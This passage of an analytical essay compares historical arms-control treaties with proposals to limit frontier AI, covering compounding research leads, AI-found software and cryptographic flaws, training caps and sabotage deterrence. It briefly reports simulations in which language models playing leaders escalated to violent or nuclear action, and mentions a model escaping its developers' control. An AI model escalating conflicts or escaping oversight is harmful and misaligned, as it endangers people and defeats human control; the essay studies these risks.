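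The freeze did not cover warheads. The 1966 memorandum already included plans to put several on each of 400 Minuteman missiles and to fit 31 submarines with the new Poseidon missile. With 16 missiles per submarine and about ten warheads per missile, those submarines alone could carry nearly 5,000 warheads on 496 launchers. McNamara had wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The United States kept them after the ABM Treaty had largely removed that reason, and the Soviet Union built its own. Both countries put their effort into weapons the agreement did not limit, as naval powers had done with cruisers in the 1920s.

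### The planners' objection

The table of Soviet deaths matters to a planner who wants to threaten cities. Many American planners wanted to destroy Soviet weapons instead, to limit the damage to the United States if war came. McNamara's staff also tabulated what Soviet ten-megaton warheads would do to the United States. Read from the bottom up, this second table shows how many lives the United States would save by destroying Soviet warheads before they arrived.

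| Soviet warheads that arrive | American deaths (millions) | Lives saved per 100 warheads destroyed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 164 | |
| 400 | 143 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 116 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 88 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 88 |

The returns from destroying enemy warheads rise steeply. Destroying the first 400 saves 21 million lives, and destroying the last 100 saves 88 million. A planner who targets enemy weapons therefore always has a reason to ask for more weapons.

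Leitenberg (2026) points out that large cities cannot move and that their number is fairly stable, so it is easy to work out how many warheads would destroy them. But the number of missiles to target depends on how many the enemy builds. If each side wants two warheads for every missile the other side has, and each missile carries one warhead, no pair of arsenals can satisfy both. Putting several warheads on each missile made this worse, because an attacker with three per missile could aim two at each of 1,000 silos using only 667 missiles. A government that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to fire first.

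McNamara argued that nobody could get near the bottom of the table. His 1966 memorandum estimated that even if the United States struck first in 1971, Soviet retaliation would kill 28 percent of Americans. A Pentagon study of the period, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, similarly cast doubt on whether even much larger missile forces could destroy a well-protected and dispersed Soviet arsenal. But the study also suggested improvements, such as bombers that could search for targets and more reliable missiles, so the steep part of the curve evidently still seemed worth pursuing.

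The arsenals suggest that planners often won this argument. According to an essay by a former Pentagon official for CSBA, a Washington research group, the two arsenals peaked at about 36,000 and 40,000 warheads. These totals include short-range weapons, but destroying a few hundred cities would not require nearly so many. The caps also tended to follow the planners' target lists. In the 1990s General John Shalikashvili, the most senior American officer, supported a ceiling of 3,500 strategic warheads because it would still cover a broad enough range of targets. The Natural Resources Defense Council later used about 1,300 warheads in a simulated attack on Russia's nuclear forces. It estimated that 1,500 would not be enough for the United States to strike the army, the leadership and industry as well.

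Both sides still made very large reductions under these limits. A 2002 treaty set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side, and New START lowered it to 1,550 in 2010. Ford says the 2002 treaty only recorded cuts that both governments had already decided to make, which would make it shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard. The cuts are still some evidence for the value view, because the two governments gave up thousands of warheads they no longer thought they needed once they feared each other less.

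### When other countries arm, and when treaties lapse

An agreement between two countries is easier to reach than a wider one, but it doesn't bind anyone else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, while China, Pakistan and others built up missiles of the same ranges. According to CSBA, Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The two governments invited other countries to join the treaty, but none did. Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop a missile that broke the limit, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The missiles had not changed much, but they had become more valuable to Russia because more of its neighbours had them.

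The ABM Treaty ended for a related reason. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia should then have needed more missiles, by the reasoning of 1966. But warhead numbers kept falling for years, probably because the planned defences were too small to stop a Russian attack.

New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, after its one permitted extension. By then, relations between the United States and Russia had collapsed over Ukraine, and China was building hundreds of new missile silos. An American planner who assigns two warheads to every silo needs 200 more warheads for every hundred silos China builds, and a treaty with Russia alone does not allow for them. The lapse contradicts the simplest version of the value view. On that version, both countries should have kept the limit, because another thousand warheads would add almost nothing to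 either country's ability to destroy the other's cities.

Restraint could outlast the treaty. In the early 1980s both superpowers roughly kept to the limits of an agreement that the US Senate had never approved, and the mutual restraint that Russia offered in February could work similarly. It would be hard to verify, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and neither country had inspected the other's bases under the treaty since March 2020. Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. Whether they do so over the next few years will be better evidence about marginal value than the treaty's lapse.

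### What did the work of low value?

| Limit | Could rivals count the weapons? | Countries that mattered most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bombing from the air, 1907 | Poorly | All the air powers | Most great powers stayed out |
| Caps on battleships, 1922 | Yes, in shipyards | Five | Held until 1936, while cruisers multiplied |
| Freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Two | Held, while warheads multiplied |
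| Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors | Two, and later several more | Failed as others armed |

Limits on battleships probably worked mainly because the ships could be counted, which gave rivals time to respond. A navy that started extra battleships would have lost its lead before it could use it. The comparison with aircraft supports this, since many of the same governments valued both weapons highly in the 1920s but capped only battleships, which they could count. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft were also improving faster, and governments are reluctant to limit weapons they expect to become more valuable.

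Nuclear arsenals are weaker evidence that limits succeed when weapons can be counted, because the low value of additional warheads also helped. Governments set their caps far above the number of warheads needed to destroy cities. At that level, only planners who wanted to target the other side's weapons had much to lose from a cap.

Fear of an expensive race explains why governments negotiated, and it gave each of them something to lose if the deal collapsed. But that fear was not enough to secure a deal. Ford notes that delegates at The Hague in 1907 also tried to limit navies, because a naval race was getting worse, and failed. Battleships were as expensive and as easy to count then as in 1922, and only a few countries had large fleets of them. The main difference in 1922 was that Germany had lost its fleet, and none of the remaining naval powers expected to go to war with each other soon.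 By 1934 Japan no longer shared that expectation.

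## How the military value of frontier AI grows

McNamara's staff could estimate what another hundred warheads would destroy, but nobody has comparable estimates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People debating limits on it often assume its military value follows a curve of a particular shape, without saying which two quantities the curve relates.

### Three curves

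Three curves describe how the military value of frontier AI grows, and they can have different shapes. The first shows how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing power. The second shows how much military advantage an army gains from a better model. The third shows how that advantage depends on a rival's lag, such as how much more it helps to be a year ahead than six months ahead. Suppose each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Returns to computing power then diminish sharply, but military advantage may jump at the same point if the latest improvement lets an army read its enemy's messages.

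Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to measure but an unreliable guide to capability. Daley points out that more efficient training methods get more out of the same computation, and that a finished model can gain new abilities by computing for longer on a problem. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reportedly trained it for less than $6 million, yet it could compete with leading American models on many tasks. They think DeepSeek almost certainly used the output of Western models, in which case Western companies in effect paid part of the cost. Their essay is advocacy, and they disclose that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing these figures.

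The available figures on military advantage mostly count activity. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) reports that Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and hit 180,000 targets in May 2026. Drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Drones clearly matter a great deal, and Ukraine relies heavily on AI to find targets for them, but these figures don't measure how much a better AI model would add.

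Observers also disagree about how far China lags behind the United States. Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity. Dodge and Hochberg think it is well behind in models and in the hardware to run them, and cite estimates that Western control of key inputs, such as chipmaking tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. Even if observers agreed on the size of the lag, they could still disagree about how much it matters, because that depends on whether the leader's advantage grows or fades.

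### A lead that widens by itself

The best argument for rising returns is that AI can help improve AI. A developer with better models can do its research faster, which gives it still better models.

In the contest model used earlier, with m = 1, a cheat that held a fixed lead of 1.5 to 1 unnoticed for three rounds gained 21.9, against a future loss of 11.4. If the lead doubles each round, to 3 and then 6, the cheat's chance of prevailing rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then 0.86. Its total gain is then about 45, roughly four times the loss. Even with m = 0.5, where the cap barely held against a fixed lead, the gain is about 25 and the cap fails.

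The loss figure is based on the rival catching up once it starts racing. If the rival could never close even the first gap, cheating would be worthwhile even if the rival noticed after one round. The cheater would gain 10 in that round, and its continuing advantage of 10 a round would then offset the 10 it spent on racing. Quick detection makes most caps safer, but it does not help if the rival cannot respond.

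AI that speeds up research does not necessarily produce a widening lead, though, because the rival's AI speeds up its research too. Suppose a developer with capability x adds half of x^φ each round, where φ measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. The leader starts at 1.5 and the follower at 1. The follower always reaches the leader's present level one round later, so the lag never changes. But the ratio between them does:

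| Rounds from the start | Leader's capability relative to the follower's if φ = 0.5 | If φ = 1 | If φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 4.04 |

The lead compounds only if φ is above 1, meaning that a developer's percentage growth rate rises with its capability. The usefulness of AI research assistants does not prove that φ is above 1. In the φ = 0.5 column, they help both developers throughout, but the lead still shrinks.

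The evidence from 2026 is mixed. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that the newest American models had solved some of the most complex open problems in mathematics. According to Ferguson, Anthropic warned in June that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement and called for a pause in AI development. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when AI agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as much of mathematics, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the possibility of self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could soon change the result.

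Rejected papers are fairly weak evidence against a compounding lead, because a developer does not need to publish anything. Much of the work that improves models has a checkable result, such as a faster program or a cheaper training run. AI could automate that work and widen a lead for some time without being good at open-ended science. Progress would slow once the remaining work needed better judgement, more chips or longer experiments, but nobody knows how large the lead would be by then.

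### Slow armies and fast followers

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Armed forces have similar bottlenecks. Even if a model could design a better drone in an afternoon, an army would still have to wait for factories, explosives and trained crews before it could use the design.

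The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. American procurement gives this some support. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which Ferguson puts at about a twentieth of Ukrainian output. The US Navy's first drones for aircraft carriers were not approved for limited production until May 2026.

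The Pentagon is also trying to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, with AI sorting the incoming information. In 2025, Congress's auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its spending on the network and measure progress (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). At that stage, the Pentagon would probably gain more from finishing the network than from a slightly better AI model.

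Slow adoption can even reverse a lead. Suppose one country develops a model a year before its rival but takes three years to put it into service, while the rival takes eighteen months. The rival's forces will have an equally good model six months earlier.

Armies can adopt new technology quickly in wartime. Ukraine's drone makers work directly with front-line units and release new versions within weeks. An army fighting for survival will accept risks that a peacetime bureaucracy would not, so a government cannot count on a rival that is slow in peacetime to stay slow during a war.

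Followers can catch up quickly too. Dodge and Hochberg say that large American and Chinese technology companies added R1 to their services within days or weeks of its release. Governments can try to protect a lead, but doing so has drawbacks. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled the models for every customer.

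Ferguson, by contrast, concludes from the same wars that AI strongly favours major powers, because large drone forces will depend on enormous data centres. He blames incompetence for Russia's failures in Ukraine and America's in Iran. He may be right about what a well-run superpower could do. But if poor organisation can cancel out such large advantages in money and technology, a better AI model adds little to a badly run army.

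### Attack first, defence later

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, so a lot depends on who gains more when both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that extra investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In their example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the half wall.

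They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. On average that leaves

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If the program has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
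|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each finds more than five, the defender fixes flaws faster than the attacker can find new usable ones.

In this model, the attacker's returns are constant for a given level of defense. If the defender has found five flaws, each flaw the attacker finds adds half a usable one on average, whether it is the attacker's second or eighth. Only the defender's work makes the attacker's effort less valuable. This is a problem for arms control because a cap that stopped both sides at five flaws each would leave attackers with more usable flaws than a much lower cap or no cap at all.

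The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix everything they find, but programmers keep writing flawed software and many organisations are slow to update it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that the country could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, because organisations had bought technology "on the cheap" and left old weaknesses in place. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find mostly the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender.

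In some kinds of fighting, more investment by both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship that defends itself with interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, and each surviving missile has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the ship fires ten interceptors, one missile hits on average. With a hundred of each, ten hit. The number of hits keeps growing because the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

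Events since late 2025 suggest that software is still at the stage where more searching helps attackers. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, so human searchers had evidently missed a lot. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first, a head start that the equal-effort table leaves out.

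Attackers have used AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign. The group tried about thirty targets and broke into about four. At that rate, three hundred attempts would yield about forty break-ins, so automation could make hackers much more productive even if no single attack got better.

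### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently led both companies to mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now used online. These weaknesses are as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the US government.

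Three days before the announcement, the NSA and the two other agencies had said that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

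These findings are some of the best evidence that the military value of AI can jump at a threshold, as the value of encryption did with key length. A modest improvement in a model could let it find a weakness that earlier versions missed. An intelligence service that found the weakness first and kept it secret might gain far more than it had from the previous ten improvements.

But two companies found weaknesses independently, so neither could have counted on being the only one with such a discovery for long. The dates of the discoveries would show how long the first company was alone, which may be one reason to withhold them. Both companies are American, so the time between their discoveries is little evidence of how far behind China is. They did warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

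Defenders can also switch to the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and, the companies say, do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Once everyone has switched, the weaknesses will be of little use except for reading messages recorded earlier. Many organisations will probably take longer, which would give attackers an advantage in the meantime. This is close to the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

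The cryptographic standards meant to replace today's will face the same kind of testing. In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on them. Whitehouse said that research was "not in the same ballpark" as the newly discovered threat. Still, if AI kept finding weaknesses in each replacement, defenders would never reach the safe outcome in the table.

### Would one level of capability be decisive?

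On a threshold view of AI, most improvements add little military value until a model reaches a level that lets its owner dominate everyone else. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 proposal in which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for such dominance. That threat makes sense only if the rivals expect dominance to last. If they could catch up in a few months, they would have little reason to risk a war by attacking data centres.

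A threshold makes cheating attractive even when it is unlikely to succeed. In the contest model, suppose cheating brings no benefit until a state reaches the decisive level, which permanently raises its chance of prevailing from 0.50 to 1. Success gains the state 50 a round, while failure loses it the 10 a round that the deal would have saved. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of success before discovery is better than one in six.

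It is hard to say what level of AI capability would be decisive. For instance, a system that could locate every enemy missile submarine might remove the fear of nuclear retaliation. But it would have to find them all at nearly the same time, and a government would have to trust it completely without ever having used it in a war. The government would also need ships and weapons to act on the information, which a lead in software would not by itself provide.

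The threshold view is sometimes compatible with limits. If everyone knew that the decisive level was far away, states would lose little by agreeing to stop well short of it. But nobody knows where that level is, or whether it exists. A government that wrongly believes it is close to the level may break a limit just as readily as one that is right.

### Different uses, different shapes

**Targeting** probably has diminishing returns for any given stock of weapons. Ukrainian forces identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones a day and AI raises the share that hit from 50 to 80 percent, adding 300 hits. Raising it to 100 percent would add only 200 more, and any further gain would require more drones.

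**Drones** may have rising returns at first, because a large coordinated attack can overwhelm a defence that would stop a small one. Ukraine's successful strikes in May 2026 were about 2.7 times its monthly average for 2025, if the counts are comparable. Losses per strike would show whether the extra attacks were as useful as the earlier ones. How returns change later depends partly on the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defending drones might one day saturate the air around a target, since the drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn.

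Cyber operations may keep gaining from better models, because access to a network tends not to last. These gains could shrink sharply if AI let defenders find flaws before software is released.

**Intelligence analysis** gains from AI that can read far more than human analysts can. But a report is useful only if it changes a decision, and a general can make only a limited number of decisions a day. Using AI as an adviser could even have negative value. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played military or foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. The models tested included GPT-4 and o1, which are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

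A compounding lead is most plausible in research, especially research on AI itself. A company can install software improvements across its computers in hours. Weapons research has more physical steps, since engineers still have to build a missile, test it and find the cause of any failure. A country's lead in AI could therefore grow rapidly while its lead in weapons grew much more slowly.

An overall limit on frontier AI would cover all these uses. A government that wanted the AI mainly for targeting might give up little, while one that expected a research breakthrough might give up a great deal.

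### Measurements that would tell the views apart

The most useful measurement would be the effect of AI on AI research. A company could give similar teams the same chips but different generations of its models, then compare how quickly the teams improve a new system. If each generation sped up progress by a larger percentage than the one before, that would be evidence that a lead in AI compounds. But the teams would have to run the whole research process, including choosing the experiments, or the test might measure only the parts that are easy to automate.

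Other measurements would help with the remaining disagreements:

| Measurement | Result expected with rising returns | Result expected with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's capability relative to the leader's, on the same open-ended tasks | Falls with each generation | Rises or stays steady |
| Time from a model's release to routine military use | Shrinks to weeks | Stays at years |
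| Results of war games between identical forces, one with a newer model | Each generation adds a larger advantage | Each generation adds a smaller one |
| Share of software flaws that two independent AI searches both find | Stays low | Rises towards 100 percent |

The last measurement also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If two random searches find 100 flaws each and 20 are the same, the program has about 500 flaws in total (100 × 100 / 20). If 80 are the same, it has about 125, and defenders are much closer to finding them all. The estimate will be too low if both searches use similar models that miss the same flaws.

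A threshold would be harder to detect in advance, because results could look flat on either side of it. War games could at least test specific capabilities that might mark a threshold, such as a system for finding submarines, against a defender who knows about the system and has had time to adapt.

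## Limits proposed for frontier AI, judged by the record

Nobody has yet measured whether a lead in AI compounds, but governments, companies and researchers are already proposing limits. Some would restrict what armies do with AI, and others would restrict how developers train it or who can buy the chips. Each proposal rests on an assumption about how much military value further AI progress would add, though supporters rarely state that assumption.

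### People in military decisions

On 20 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would apply to a drone that picks out a tank in the last seconds of its flight, while the second would allow that drone as long as a person had ordered the offensive.

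Neither government has published an agreed text. Xi said at the meeting that AI must always remain under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that narrower commitment in its written summary.

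An army gives up little by promising to keep people in decisions if removing them would add little military value. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to approve a target and can approve 120 an hour. An army that finds 100 targets an hour gains almost nothing by removing the officer, and an army that finds 1,000 can appoint nine officers. But adding officers won't help a ship that has ten seconds to stop a missile, or a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. The narrow version of the promise lets armies automate these decisions, where automation is most valuable.

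Outsiders could hardly check compliance with either version. A drone looks the same whether or not a person chose its target, and an engineer can remove the approval step with a software update. An officer could also meet a requirement for human involvement by approving 1,000 targets without looking at them.

The closest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. Like the new understanding, it has no inspectors, and it restricts one use of a technology while protecting the uses that armies valued. It has largely held, so the new understanding could hold too, despite weak verification. But unlike the new understanding, the laser ban has a written definition of what it prohibits, and even that left a dispute over how the ban applies to people using binoculars.

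### Warnings and talks

The two governments have put more in writing about warning each other. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government called it AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

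The agreement left out most of the practical details. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

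Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

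A warning channel does not limit anyone's capabilities, so it can suit governments that expect a lot from each improvement in AI. It does require them to share information. A government would probably report a model that had escaped its developers' control and was attacking computers in both countries, but it would be much less willing to report a new weakness in widely used cryptography, because its rival could exploit that weakness. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped them communicate in a crisis but did not reduce either side's arsenal.

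### Declaring large training runs

Daley considers a more demanding form of warning. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on certain chips. National laws would require AI companies and data centres to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Developers could still build larger models, but doing so in secret would be illegal.

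A large training run is a good target for monitoring because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and usually a building that satellites can see. But inspectors might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, or which data centres support its military. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country could also check what the system collected. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined state.

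Timing matters as much as secrecy. If an undeclared training run lasts 90 days and a rival needs 30 days to respond, monitors have to notice it within the first 60. Finding it on day 91 would be too late, because the owner could already have copied the finished model to other computers.

Daley thinks such a deal is possible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The American and Soviet nuclear agreements rested partly on the two sides being roughly equal and able to destroy each other. An AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The country that expected to win would have little reason to help its rival know when the race was about to end.

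Remarks by American officials make the United States look like the less willing partner in the deal Daley describes. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But neither man claimed that the lead would produce a permanent monopoly, so their remarks do not rule out the deal.

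Declarations resemble the register of objects launched into space, and Russia now leaves its military satellites off that register. But a hidden training run would be harder to find than an unregistered satellite, especially if its owner split it across several data centres.

### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The cap would be about a twentieth of that.

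The treaty would also bring chips into monitored data centres, except for small clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Some arithmetic shows why Scher and colleagues set that limit so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The last column in the table is for the case where better methods let developers get the same model with a tenth of the computation.

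| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to train an equally good model with better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 160 | 6 months | 18 days |
| 1,600 | 18 days | 2 days |

Companies have bought millions of these chips, and a government that hid just 1,600 of them could break the cap in less than three weeks. Better training methods would make the problem worse, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to enforce. Inspectors could count chips much as rival navies counted battleships, but policing the research would be more like policing germ laboratories, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a dangerous one.

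Scher and colleagues assume that past some point, further capability has negative value for its owner, because people might lose control of the AI. A government that shared this belief would give up little by accepting the cap, but one that expected to control a superintelligent system would give up a great deal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

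The treaty would also need rules for how a country leaves and how the treaty itself ends. Finke found that most past agreements covered only leaving. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips intact could start a large training run within days. Two years' notice, as the naval treaty required, would help the other members only if inspectors stayed in the country's data centres until the notice period ended.

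Ending the whole limit is difficult for a different reason. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development can proceed safely, but governments may disagree about when that is. If every member had to consent, a country that was behind could refuse in order to hold back the leader. If any member could end the treaty alone, the government most confident that AI development was safe would decide for everyone. A fixed term, like that of the 1899 balloon ban, would avoid the dispute, but the necessary safety research might not be finished when the term ended.

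### A cap that companies would set

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The companies could raise each limit after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

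Their suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives four correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 2 × 2 × 8 × 8, or 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, the model's perplexity. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

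Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A floor on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

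States have got around caps on a single measure before. Navies built cruisers when a treaty capped battleships, and the superpowers added warheads when they froze the number of launchers. A cap on several measures, including performance on long tasks, would be harder to get around, but it would also give companies more to argue about. When the League of Nations discussed limits on air power, each government proposed the measure that suited it best.

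The proposal assumes that the danger rises in steps and that companies can recognise each step before they reach it. If they can, each company gives up a little profit or prestige at each pause while the others wait too. Checking compliance would probably require outside testers with access to unreleased models, because a company could withhold its best one. Some important developers may also stay out. The renewed balloon ban failed, although Britain and the United States ratified it, because the other great powers did not. Similarly, an agreement among American companies would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

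### Keeping chips from a rival

The US government already limits AI by restricting what others can buy. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that China could buy, and buyers needed a licence. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on 16 November, and the new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. Renting had been an obvious gap because a company can train a model on chips in another country without importing them.

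U.S. export controls on AI chips make sense only if more computing power would give China a significant advantage. If the returns to computing power had flattened, the United States would lose sales and gain almost nothing. Allowing sales of the H200 while withholding better chips implies either that officials think the last increment of chip quality matters most or that they compromised between security and trade.

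Chips are easier to control than encryption software, which anyone could copy. Customs officers can look for chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the controls still deny China chips without its consent, so it breaks no promise by smuggling them or making its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build up domestic production, which he thought was probably many years behind. Asia Times had reported in July that Chinese commentators expected more restrictions to push companies further towards self-sufficiency. The small number of orders fits that prediction, though Bessent has an interest in describing China's chips as poor.

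Export controls could also help or hinder a treaty. The United States could offer to relax them in return for monitoring, the kind of concession that Coe and Vaynman think makes deals possible. But if China made its own chips, it would gain less from the offer, and Washington would have no sales records from which to estimate how many chips China had.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat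 of sabotage already exists, and they want governments to make deterrence more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

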